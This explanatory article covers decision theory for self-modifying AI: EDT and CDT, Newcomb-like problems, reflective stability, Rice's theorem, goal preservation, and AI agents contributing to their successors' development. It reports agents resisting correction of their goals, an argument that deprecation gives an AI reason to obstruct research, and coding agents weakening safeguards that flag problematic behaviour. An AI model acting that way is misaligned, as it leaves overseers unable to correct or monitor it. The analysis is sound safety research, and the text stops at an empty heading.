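# Self-Modifying AI and the Case for Reflectively Consistent Decision Theories

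## What are decision theories, self-modifying agents and successor agents?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. A decision theory is a rule for choosing among the available options based on the agent's beliefs and preferences. Philosophers and economists mostly apply such rules to people, who can do little to change how they decide. By contrast, an AI system that can edit the code behind its choices, or design the system that replaces it, has to choose how it or its successor will make decisions. Some decision theories recommend a different decision theory when an agent applies them to that choice. An agent is reflectively consistent if it can approve of building a successor that decides the same way it does. Several researchers have tried to work out which decision theory such an agent would follow.

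### Expected utility

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the usual way of finding these numbers, which uses lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. We then offer the person a lottery between those two cities and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

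To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an option A and possible states of the world S₁ to Sₙ:

EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × u(A, Sₙ)

Thoma's *Decision Theory* applies this to the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Living on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it leaks, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than that of staying at home. Thoma also separates three uses for a decision theory. An agent can use it to decide what to do, an observer can use it to judge whether a choice was rational, and someone who knows enough about an agent's beliefs and preferences can use it to predict the agent's choices.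 A theory may work well for one of these uses and badly for another.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The sailor's choice does not affect whether the boat is sound or leaky, but choices often do change the odds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. The formula must therefore use the probability of each state *if* the agent takes the option, and decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means.

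Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an option as evidence about the state of the world. The agent uses the conditional probability P(S | A), the probability it would give state S on learning that it had chosen option A, and so ranks its options by how good the news of each would be. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what the option would cause. If the option has no influence on a state, the agent keeps the probability it gave that state before the choice, whatever the option might reveal about it. The two theories agree in the exam example, but they can disagree when one event is evidence of another without causing it. For instance, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, there is some reason to expect heads next time, but the first toss doesn't affect the second.

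This difference leads to a disagreement about money in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

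| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and that utility is linear in money. If the agent learned that it had taken one box, it would be 99% sure that the million was there, so EDT values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it learned that it had taken both, it would be 99% sure that the million was not there, so EDT values taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and with these prizes it would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%.

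For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. The agent's choice can't change q. Taking only that box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so CDT recommends it.

Those who favour one box point out that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists concede this, but reply that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people. EDT looks like the worse theory in other cases. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes one in which a gene causes both a taste for chewing gum and fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, abscesses kill 89% of those who chew gum and 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, they kill 8% of those who chew and 11% of those who don't. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both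 groups, but deciding to chew suggests that one has the gene, so an agent following EDT avoids gum. Some defenders of EDT deny that it leads to this choice, using an argument called the tickle defence, which they think also leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, which needs no predictor, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each cares only about its own payoff. In this version, the second player is an exact copy of the first and runs the same procedure on the same information.

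| First player's payoff | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An evidential agent knows that its copy makes the same choice it does, so cooperation is worth 2 and defection 1, and it cooperates. A causal agent assigns some probability q to its copy cooperating and holds q fixed whatever it does itself. Cooperation is then worth 2q and defection 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, which is always 1 more. The agent defects, its copy defects for the same reason, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Causal decision theorists don't consider this a refutation because, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperating with one's twin is "auspicious but not efficacious."

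Problems like these, in which the choice is linked to the outcome by something other than its effects, are called Newcomb-like problems. The link can be a prediction, a copy of the agent or shared genes. Arbital's online reference article *Newcomblike decision problems* gives voting as perhaps the most realistic example, since a large electorate probably contains people who reason much as any given voter does. Predictions and copies are less far-fetched when the agent is software, because anyone with the files can copy a program or run it in advance to see what it will do.

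### Rewriting oneself as building another agent

Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own future decision procedure, goals or code. A successor is an agent that another agent builds, trains or turns itself into. By these definitions, the successor of a program that rewrites itself is the program that runs after the change.

Self-modification and building a successor can be treated together because the agent compares the same things in both cases. An agent considering a rewrite of its own code decides using its current procedure. The new procedure affects the decision only through the agent's predictions about what situations the new procedure will meet and how it will respond to them. An agent designing a separate machine has to make the same predictions, and it weighs them with the same current beliefs and preferences. Leaving the code unchanged is equivalent to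 choosing a successor identical to the present agent.

Philosophers have a version of this idea that involves no software. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it. An agent that can bind itself has extra options, one for each comprehensive strategy, and each leads to the same outcome as following that strategy. These options can help an agent that always follows its decision theory, whereas willpower alone cannot, because such an agent can only resolve to do what it would have done anyway. The ability to install new code is an extra option of roughly this kind.

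Rewriting oneself differs from building a successor in some ways. A machine that builds another may keep running beside it, and the two may then face each other in something like the prisoner's dilemma. An agent might also care whether the agent that continues is really itself, as most people would. But if its preferences concern only how the world turns out, it has no reason to care whether the later decision-maker is the old hardware or a new machine, as long as the results are the same.

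### Four notions of consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if its later self will still want to do what it now wants its later self to do. Yudkowsky illustrates the failure with preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose a person with these preferences plays a game. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, a switch determines the prize: $2,400 if it is set to Y, or a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 if it is set to X. The switch starts at Y. Before noon, the player prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, and so pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the die shows 34 or less, the player now prefers the certain $2,400 and pays another penny to move the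 switch back to Y, losing two pennies to leave it where it started.

Everyone in this game keeps the same way of deciding, but it favors different choices at different times. Such conflicts can also arise without changing desires. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the principle that if it is rational to choose a plan, it should also be rational to carry it out. He describes a scenario in which some forms of CDT violate this principle, even though the agent's basic desires are stable and it learns nothing relevant along the way.

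An agent is reflectively consistent if it can approve of building a successor that makes decisions the same way it does. Consider a satisficer, an agent that is content with any option whose expected utility is above some threshold, say 10, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose it can build another satisficer with the same threshold, and that doing so has an expected utility of 12. This is above the threshold, so it can approve, which makes it reflectively consistent. Suppose it can also build a maximiser, an agent that always takes the best option it can find, and that doing so has an expected utility of 30. The satisficer can approve of this too, and might build whichever successor it thinks of first.

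Reflective stability is a stricter condition, which the satisficer fails. A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would give that feature to every successor it chose to build. For example, a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world expects a successor with some other goal to make fewer paperclips. Its goal is stable because, under ordinary circumstances, it will build only successors that share it. Satisficing is not stable, since the satisficer may build a maximiser to replace itself. The satisficer's goal is not stable either, since it could approve a successor that pursued something else, provided that the side effects brought the expected utility above 10. Someone who chose a satisficer because an agent that settles for "enough" seemed less dangerous would have a guarantee only about the original machine. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb-like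 problems can have reason to replace itself with a non-CDT agent, so it is not even reflectively consistent.

A decision theory is self-recommending if it recommends itself when applied to the choice of which decision theory to use. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes, that the question of what decision method to use for a sequence of problems "is itself a decision problem", and that a rule general enough to apply to it may recommend a conflicting rule. Whether a theory is self-recommending does not depend on any agent being able to rewrite itself.

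It is also unreasonable to expect a theory to recommend itself from every standpoint. Meacham imagines an agent who knows that a coin has landed heads but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. Given what she knows now, a rule of always betting on heads would serve her better than her usual decision theory, but the problem is her memory loss rather than the theory. Meacham therefore limits the test to agents who expect to revise their beliefs properly, keep the same utilities and follow the rule they adopt. Even then, he finds one case in which EDT does not recommend itself and another in which CDT does not.

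Plain expected utility theory does better. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, supposes that an agent will face a decision problem but does not yet know which one. In each possible problem, maximising expected utility selects an option at least as good, by the agent's present estimate, as the one any rival theory would select. The same holds on average across the problems, so the theory recommends itself. As Pettigrew grants, self-recommendation is weak evidence of merit, because a theory that permits every option achieves it trivially. The satisficer is reflectively consistent because of similar leniency. Failure to self-recommend is more informative, and *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) shows that theories that allow for attitudes to risk undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about future decisions.

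The proof for expected utility assumes that the states of the world do not depend on the option chosen. That assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box correlate with the agent's choice. An agent with a different decision rule would, in effect, face different boxes. In 2023, Pettigrew left the causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory for future work. In *Lecture 4*, an Oxford lecture handout, Pettigrew (2025) was still asking whether every theory for such problems undermines itself.

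### From choosing a theory to designing a machine

Skyrms asked his question about rational choice in general, and Yudkowsky applied it to an agent that can act on the answer. His paper, from the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed timeless decision theory, under which an agent treats its decision as the output of a computation that other processes may share. He argued that an evidential or causal agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. Two related theories are updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Under UDT, an agent picks the response it would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. Under FDT, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere or that someone may be predicting.

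In *Understanding Trust*, Demski gives two easily confused reasons for caring about reflective consistency. The first concerns rationality, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. The second concerns whether an AI system's desirable properties, including safety, will persist as it changes. *Reflective Decision Theory*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a stronger version of the safety argument. It claims that understanding how a self-modifying AI would behave in problems like Newcomb's requires a reflectively consistent decision theory, and that such an AI would need reflective consistency to keep a friendly system of values as it modifies itself.

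That argument assumes a lot. A designer might know exactly which decision theory a system follows today but not what the system will do after it rewrites itself, or what a system it builds will do. How well can anyone predict the behaviour of agents that change themselves or choose their successors? Would it help if an agent followed a decision theory that it had no reason to abandon?

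## What can theory predict about an agent that rewrites itself?

### No test works on every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. The theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. One example is never outputting a command to delete the log files. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover having at most 100 states, because that is a property of the program's description, which anyone can check by counting.

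The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for some behavioural property, and assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Some other program, G, must have the property. We could then find out whether a program M halts on an input x by writing a new program that accepts any input y, runs M on x, discards the result, and then runs G on y. If M halts on x, the new program behaves exactly like G and has the property. If M never halts on x, the new program never reaches G, so it runs forever on every input and lacks the property. The checker could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input, which Turing showed is impossible.

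Self-modification does not make this worse, because a program that rewrites itself behaves just like a fixed program that stores the current version of the rewritable code as data and runs it. The theorem already covers fixed programs.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but we can still be right about particular ones. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print 0 will never print 1. A checker can also accept only the programs for which it finds a proof and reject all others, including many harmless ones. Such a checker is enough for a designer, who can choose to write a program that is easy to prove things about. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given standard, then reaches the same conclusion and recommends building systems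 with guarantees from the start.

The designer of a self-modifying program has to prove something about every program it might install. One approach is to let it install new code only with a proof that the code is acceptable. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is hard. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works roughly this way, rewriting its code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. However, Löb's theorem limits how far such a machine can trust the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does.

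Verification can also be possible in principle but require too much computation to be practical. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results of this kind. For example, verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method handles every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow. As the paper notes, this doesn't make every restricted system hard to verify. But developers train neural networks to perform well, and rarely to be easy to verify, so the computation required is probably a bigger obstacle in practice than Rice's theorem.

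### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

We can sometimes predict how things will turn out without knowing what an agent will do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they could still expect it to win. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he couldn't write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself.

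Chess ratings quantify such expectations. According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a lead of 100 rating points predicts that the stronger player will score 64% of the available game points. The standard formula gives about 91% for a lead of 400. These forecasts use the players' past results and no information about their next moves.

Suppose you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you would much rather play RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecast of the result depends on knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves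 in order to win, which the move probabilities don't capture.

Like Deep Blue's programmers, an agent that builds a more capable successor must decide whether to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains. A reader of that page objected that one could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand, given enough time. This is true, and a designer can likewise run a copy of a successor in a simulation, but only in situations the designer thinks to include. The principle also fails in simple games like noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play and a cleverer opponent can't find better moves.

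Predicting what an agent will achieve depends on knowing its goal. Deep Blue's programmers would have had little reason to expect it to win if it might have started playing to lose. An agent that can rewrite itself could change its goal, so we need some reason to think it won't.

### Would an agent change its own goal?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an agent that can rewrite itself usually would not change its goals. Like the machine described earlier that cares only about paperclips, the agent judges a change of goal by its current goal, and by that standard the change usually looks bad. This applies to almost any goal about the future. Omohundro described goal preservation as a tendency that agents will have unless something counteracts it, and allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

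Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. A defender of Omohundro can reply that the agent still has the old goal when it chooses whether to drop it. If the agent ranks its options by how many paperclips there will be, for example, and dropping the goal would lead to fewer, then an agent that drops it is choosing an option it ranks lower. This reply works for agents that evaluate the future in that way, but an agent that cares only about the present moment, for instance, has no such reason to protect its goal.

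Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents the argument applies to. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and selects the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A policy assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. The agent chooses using a value function, which gives each option an expected score. They consider three types of value function.

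Suppose the agent now has utility function u and policy π, and is considering a change to u′ and π′. Let h be the history up to and including the next observation. Let V(h; u, π) be the utility expected after that if u does the scoring and π does the choosing. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. For a single modification, the three value functions are roughly:

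Hedonistic: E[u′(h) + γV(h; u′, π)]

Ignorant: E[u(h) + γV(h; u, π)]

Realistic: E[u(h) + γV(h; u, π′)]

A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep making its choices. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its new policy will do after it modifies itself.

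Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it has three games left, gets a utility of 1 for each win, and expects to win 60% of the time. After the change it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, and would win perhaps 10% of its games. Ignoring discounting, the values are:

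| | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the utility function alone | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Make it always return 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because its future self will give every game full marks. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may type the command by accident. Similarly, a Mars rover that leaves its own computer out of its plans could damage itself by driving into a rock. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it wants to win and can see that changing the function would make it stop winning.

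Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and judges them by the current utility function. They prove the "if" part by induction. Suppose the agent's present policy is optimal according to its original utility function. Installing a policy that did worse after some possible observation would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent would not install it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and by the same reasoning so is every later one. Their argument for the "only if" part is looser, because they show that two other types of value function can fail but don't consider every possible type. Indeed, they mention that a utility function could penalise self-modification, though this would also discourage useful changes.

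The theorem shows that self-modification is "harmless" only in the sense that the agent will do as well by its original utility function as it would have done without the ability to change itself. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also switch off any process meant to teach it better values, or stop exploring when exploration lowers its expected utility. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent hacking the program that reports who won, since the agent could do that without changing its utility function.

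Two of the theorem's assumptions matter especially here. The first is that the agent already makes perfect choices, which removes the most obvious reason to rewrite itself, to choose better. The second is that the agent's observations don't depend on its modifications. This excludes Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the agent's code, because what the predictor puts in the box depends on the policy the agent has installed. The theorem is therefore compatible with the claim that a CDT agent facing such predictors would want to replace its decision theory.

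### Small errors in choosing successors

What happens to an agent that chooses well but not perfectly? Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied this in the same model. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the expected utility of its choice is never more than ε below that of the best one. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the most it can ever expect is 1/(1 − γ). They found that if such an agent can modify itself, the expected loss at step t can be as large as:

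min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent can expect at most 10 in total, so its initial loss is at most a thousandth of that. But the bound on its loss rises to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 the bound reaches 10, which means the agent may be achieving nothing.

This happens because of discounting. Seen from the first step, a loss at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ times its size. A successor that behaves terribly only in the distant future can therefore look almost as good as the best one, and an agent that tolerates errors of size ε may install it. An agent doesn't have this problem if it can't modify itself and its fixed procedure stays within ε of the best choice in every situation. Once an agent can replace its procedure, only its first choice is sure to be within ε of the best.

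The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe, so in particular cases the loss can come much sooner. With the same numbers, the agent could install a successor that fails completely after an observation that has a one in a thousand chance of occurring. That failure would lose 9 units of utility, but the expected loss is only 0.009, which is within the permitted error.

Tětek and colleagues also consider perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. These agents lose utility, but self-modification doesn't make the loss grow over time. For example, if the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is again 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 at any stage. Such an agent consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal and never installs a successor that looks worse by its own standards.

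These are worst cases, so an imperfect agent may not deteriorate this badly. In the model, the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and humans cannot correct it. Errors in real systems might also partly cancel out. Still, the result shows that the theorem about perfect agents gives no long-term guarantee for nearly perfect ones.

### Keeping the ability to learn

An agent could keep its goal and still make itself worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a system that learns to classify examples and can change the set of predictors it chooses from. They ask when it keeps a standard guarantee from learning theory, which is that some finite number of examples is enough to bring its error, with high probability, close to the lowest its predictors can achieve, whatever distribution the examples come from.

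The answer depends on capacity, measured here by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of predictors can label in every possible way. Suppose the system classifies points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial of degree d. It can match any labelling of d + 1 different points, so the VC dimension is d + 1. With polynomials of degree 19, it could fit 20 different training points perfectly even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing coins. A perfect fit would then give no evidence of how well the system will do on new examples.

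Now suppose the system raises the degree by one whenever doing so improves its score on the data it has. If nothing limits the degree, the capacity can grow without bound. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the VC dimension of all the predictors the system could reach, taken together. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a set containing one predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can move between infinitely many such sets may be able to reach a predictor that fits any labelling.

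They also propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The new predictor must do better than the current one on separate validation data by a fixed margin plus an allowance for sampling error, and it must belong to a family of limited capacity that the designers chose before looking at that data. With high probability, every change that passes both tests lowers the true error by at least the margin. If the system starts with an error of 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and the margin is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

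This works only as long as the system doesn't change the rule. An agent that wants a change the rule forbids may have a reason to weaken the rule first. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring any change to the rule to preserve the limit on capacity, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

A system that loses the guarantee may still learn. Large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts, and a self-modifying system might too. The theorem also assumes that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, but an agent that acts in the world affects what it sees next. Even if such an agent's capacity were limited, a guarantee would need a different statistical argument.

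### When does self-improvement level off?

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) study how far a system can improve. They consider AI agents that repeatedly revise a piece of code, and distinguish those whose set of reachable changes stays fixed from those whose set expands. They call this the stationarity dichotomy.

If the reachable set is fixed and its best result has quality B, an agent that starts at quality V₀ can gain at most B − V₀ in total. For example, an agent that starts at 0.6 and can't get above 0.9 can gain 0.1 at most three times. If it improves in every round, its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent that kept gaining at least some fixed amount per round would eventually pass any ceiling, so its reachable set would have to keep growing. But a growing set doesn't guarantee such gains. If an agent gains 0.1 in the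 first round and half as much in each round after that, its total gain never exceeds 0.2, even if each step opens up new possibilities.

The mathematics is simple, but the result depends heavily on how quality is measured. A test score that can't exceed 100% must level off even if the ability behind it keeps growing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a fixed maximum is the difficult part, and that an open-ended task might not have one.

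The paper's practical concern is systems whose trained model stays the same while the software around it changes. This software, called the scaffold, includes the model's tools, tests and instructions. An agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation, and keeps it for later rounds, can make changes that it previously had no way to check. If rewriting the scaffold expands what the system can do, freezing the model guarantees at most that there is a ceiling. An auditor still wouldn't know how high the ceiling is or how quickly the system will approach it. The paper proposes testing this by giving one model progressively better scaffolds, but does not run the experiment. In its data on coding agents, improvement levels off, but human programmers' edits from before AI tools follow a similar pattern, so a fixed reachable set may not be the reason.

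Unlimited improvement requires this expansion of possibilities, but Wang and colleagues' learning guarantee requires a limit on the set of predictors. The two requirements can be compatible, because the limit on capacity can rise as the system collects more data. A system that expands faster than it collects data may keep accepting changes that only appear to be improvements.

### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

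Many accounts of AI risk assume that a capable AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, uses the usual arguments for AI risk to challenge this assumption. If humans should fear building a more capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs, then an AI should fear building one for the same reason.

Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI can't easily give its successor the same goal, because the goal that an AI acquires in training can differ from the one its developers rewarded. Suppose that developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclips. It then trains a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient than bending and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but from the first AI's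 point of view it is a powerful rival that would use the metal for something else. The first AI can't copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to interpret.

An AI could make exact copies of itself instead. Salib replies that if its goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend", each copy will want to do the bending itself, so they will compete. Faster hardware would be safer, but even that might change the AI's behaviour and values.

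Whether an AI acts on these worries depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the risk, improve itself, and align an improved system with its own goals. Salib expects the abilities to arrive in that order. Recognising the risk seems to need only some of the understanding that self-improvement needs, and there are probably many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned. An AI at about human level would then see the danger before it could remove it, and would hold off on improving itself. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at around that level, "at least if AIs have their way". If aligning a successor turned out to be easier than improving it, AIs would not need to wait, but Salib thinks humans would then find alignment easy too.

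The argument assumes what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, which foresees how changing its goals would change its behavior and judges the result by its current goals. A hedonistic agent would accept different goals as long as its future self was satisfied, and an ignorant agent would not foresee the change in behavior. An agent that chooses imperfectly might also approve a successor whose goals would drift much later.

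Even a realistic agent would have to compare the risk of building a successor with the alternative of going without one. Suppose it expects to achieve 20% of what it wants without a successor, 90% with an aligned one and nothing with a misaligned one. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of alignment is above 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. An agent that expects humans to replace it soon has even less to lose. Salib notes that developers will probably stop running old models once they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for an AI to obstruct their research. It could equally be a reason for the AI to risk building its own successor.

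The claim that alignment is as hard for AIs as for humans is also uncertain. An AI might be able to run experiments on thousands of copies of itself, or make changes small enough to check one at a time. If its goal concerned the total amount of bent metal, regardless of who bent it, its copies would be allies. Salib thinks self-centred goals are more likely because developers usually reward an AI for what it does itself. But that reward is compatible with either goal, and the argument about paperclips is itself a reason not to infer an AI's goals from its reward.

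AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. These systems were working on goals that engineers had given them, which shows that progress toward a successor can continue even if no AI has its own goal of building one. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which is about AIs that pursue their own goals and are free to refuse.

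Salib recognises that competition could push AIs to improve themselves even if each would prefer that none of them did. He suggests that they might avoid this by showing each other their code, or by relying on the fact that exact copies will make the same choice. But as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma between copies, an agent that follows CDT defects even when it knows that its copy will do the same. Whether an agreement among copies to hold back succeeds could therefore depend on which decision theory they follow.

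## What happens when present AI systems modify themselves or build successors?

### How much AI research do AI systems do?

The AI agents that help companies build their next models are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can write code, run it and respond to the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much such agents contribute to the company's research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

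OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned over the summer which tasks the agents usually fail and stopped delegating those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. Running time doesn't measure the quality of the work, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. For the model GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, the model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude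 counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

It is harder to say how much this speeds up research. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. The experiment covered only one well-defined task, and everyone had an AI model to help, so it did not measure the speedup over working without AI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents' poor performance on less well-defined research as an unsolved bottleneck but leaves open whether progress depends on removing it.

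People still set the goals of this work, but the agents can affect what their successors are like. In October, as EconoTimes also reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Those edits, whatever led to them, affected how well people could monitor later systems.

### Code, weights and the improving procedure

Suppose a coding agent often hands in work without running the tests. Its developers, or the agent itself, could add "run the tests" to its instructions. They could instead train the model on examples of agents running tests, which would change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Or they could change the procedure that reviews the agent's failures and proposes fixes, so that it looks for skipped checks of every kind.

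Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of such methods, cover all of these changes with one formula. Let X⁽ᵏ⁾ be the part of the system that changes at version k, and Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ the feedback on how that version did. Then:

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. In ordinary optimisation the improver stays the same from one version to the next. Recursive self-improvement requires X to include the improver, so that later changes come from a procedure the system has revised. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, and allows that a person may still approve each change.

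How easily people can check a change depends on where it is made. A person can read a new line in a prompt, but new weights are billions of numbers, and a developer has to learn what they do mostly by testing. A new improver is also hard to check, because it may leave the system's present behaviour unchanged and show its effects only several versions later.

Asking a model to criticise and redo an answer does not change the model's weights, the surrounding code or the improver, so the next task starts with the same system.

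### Hyperagents

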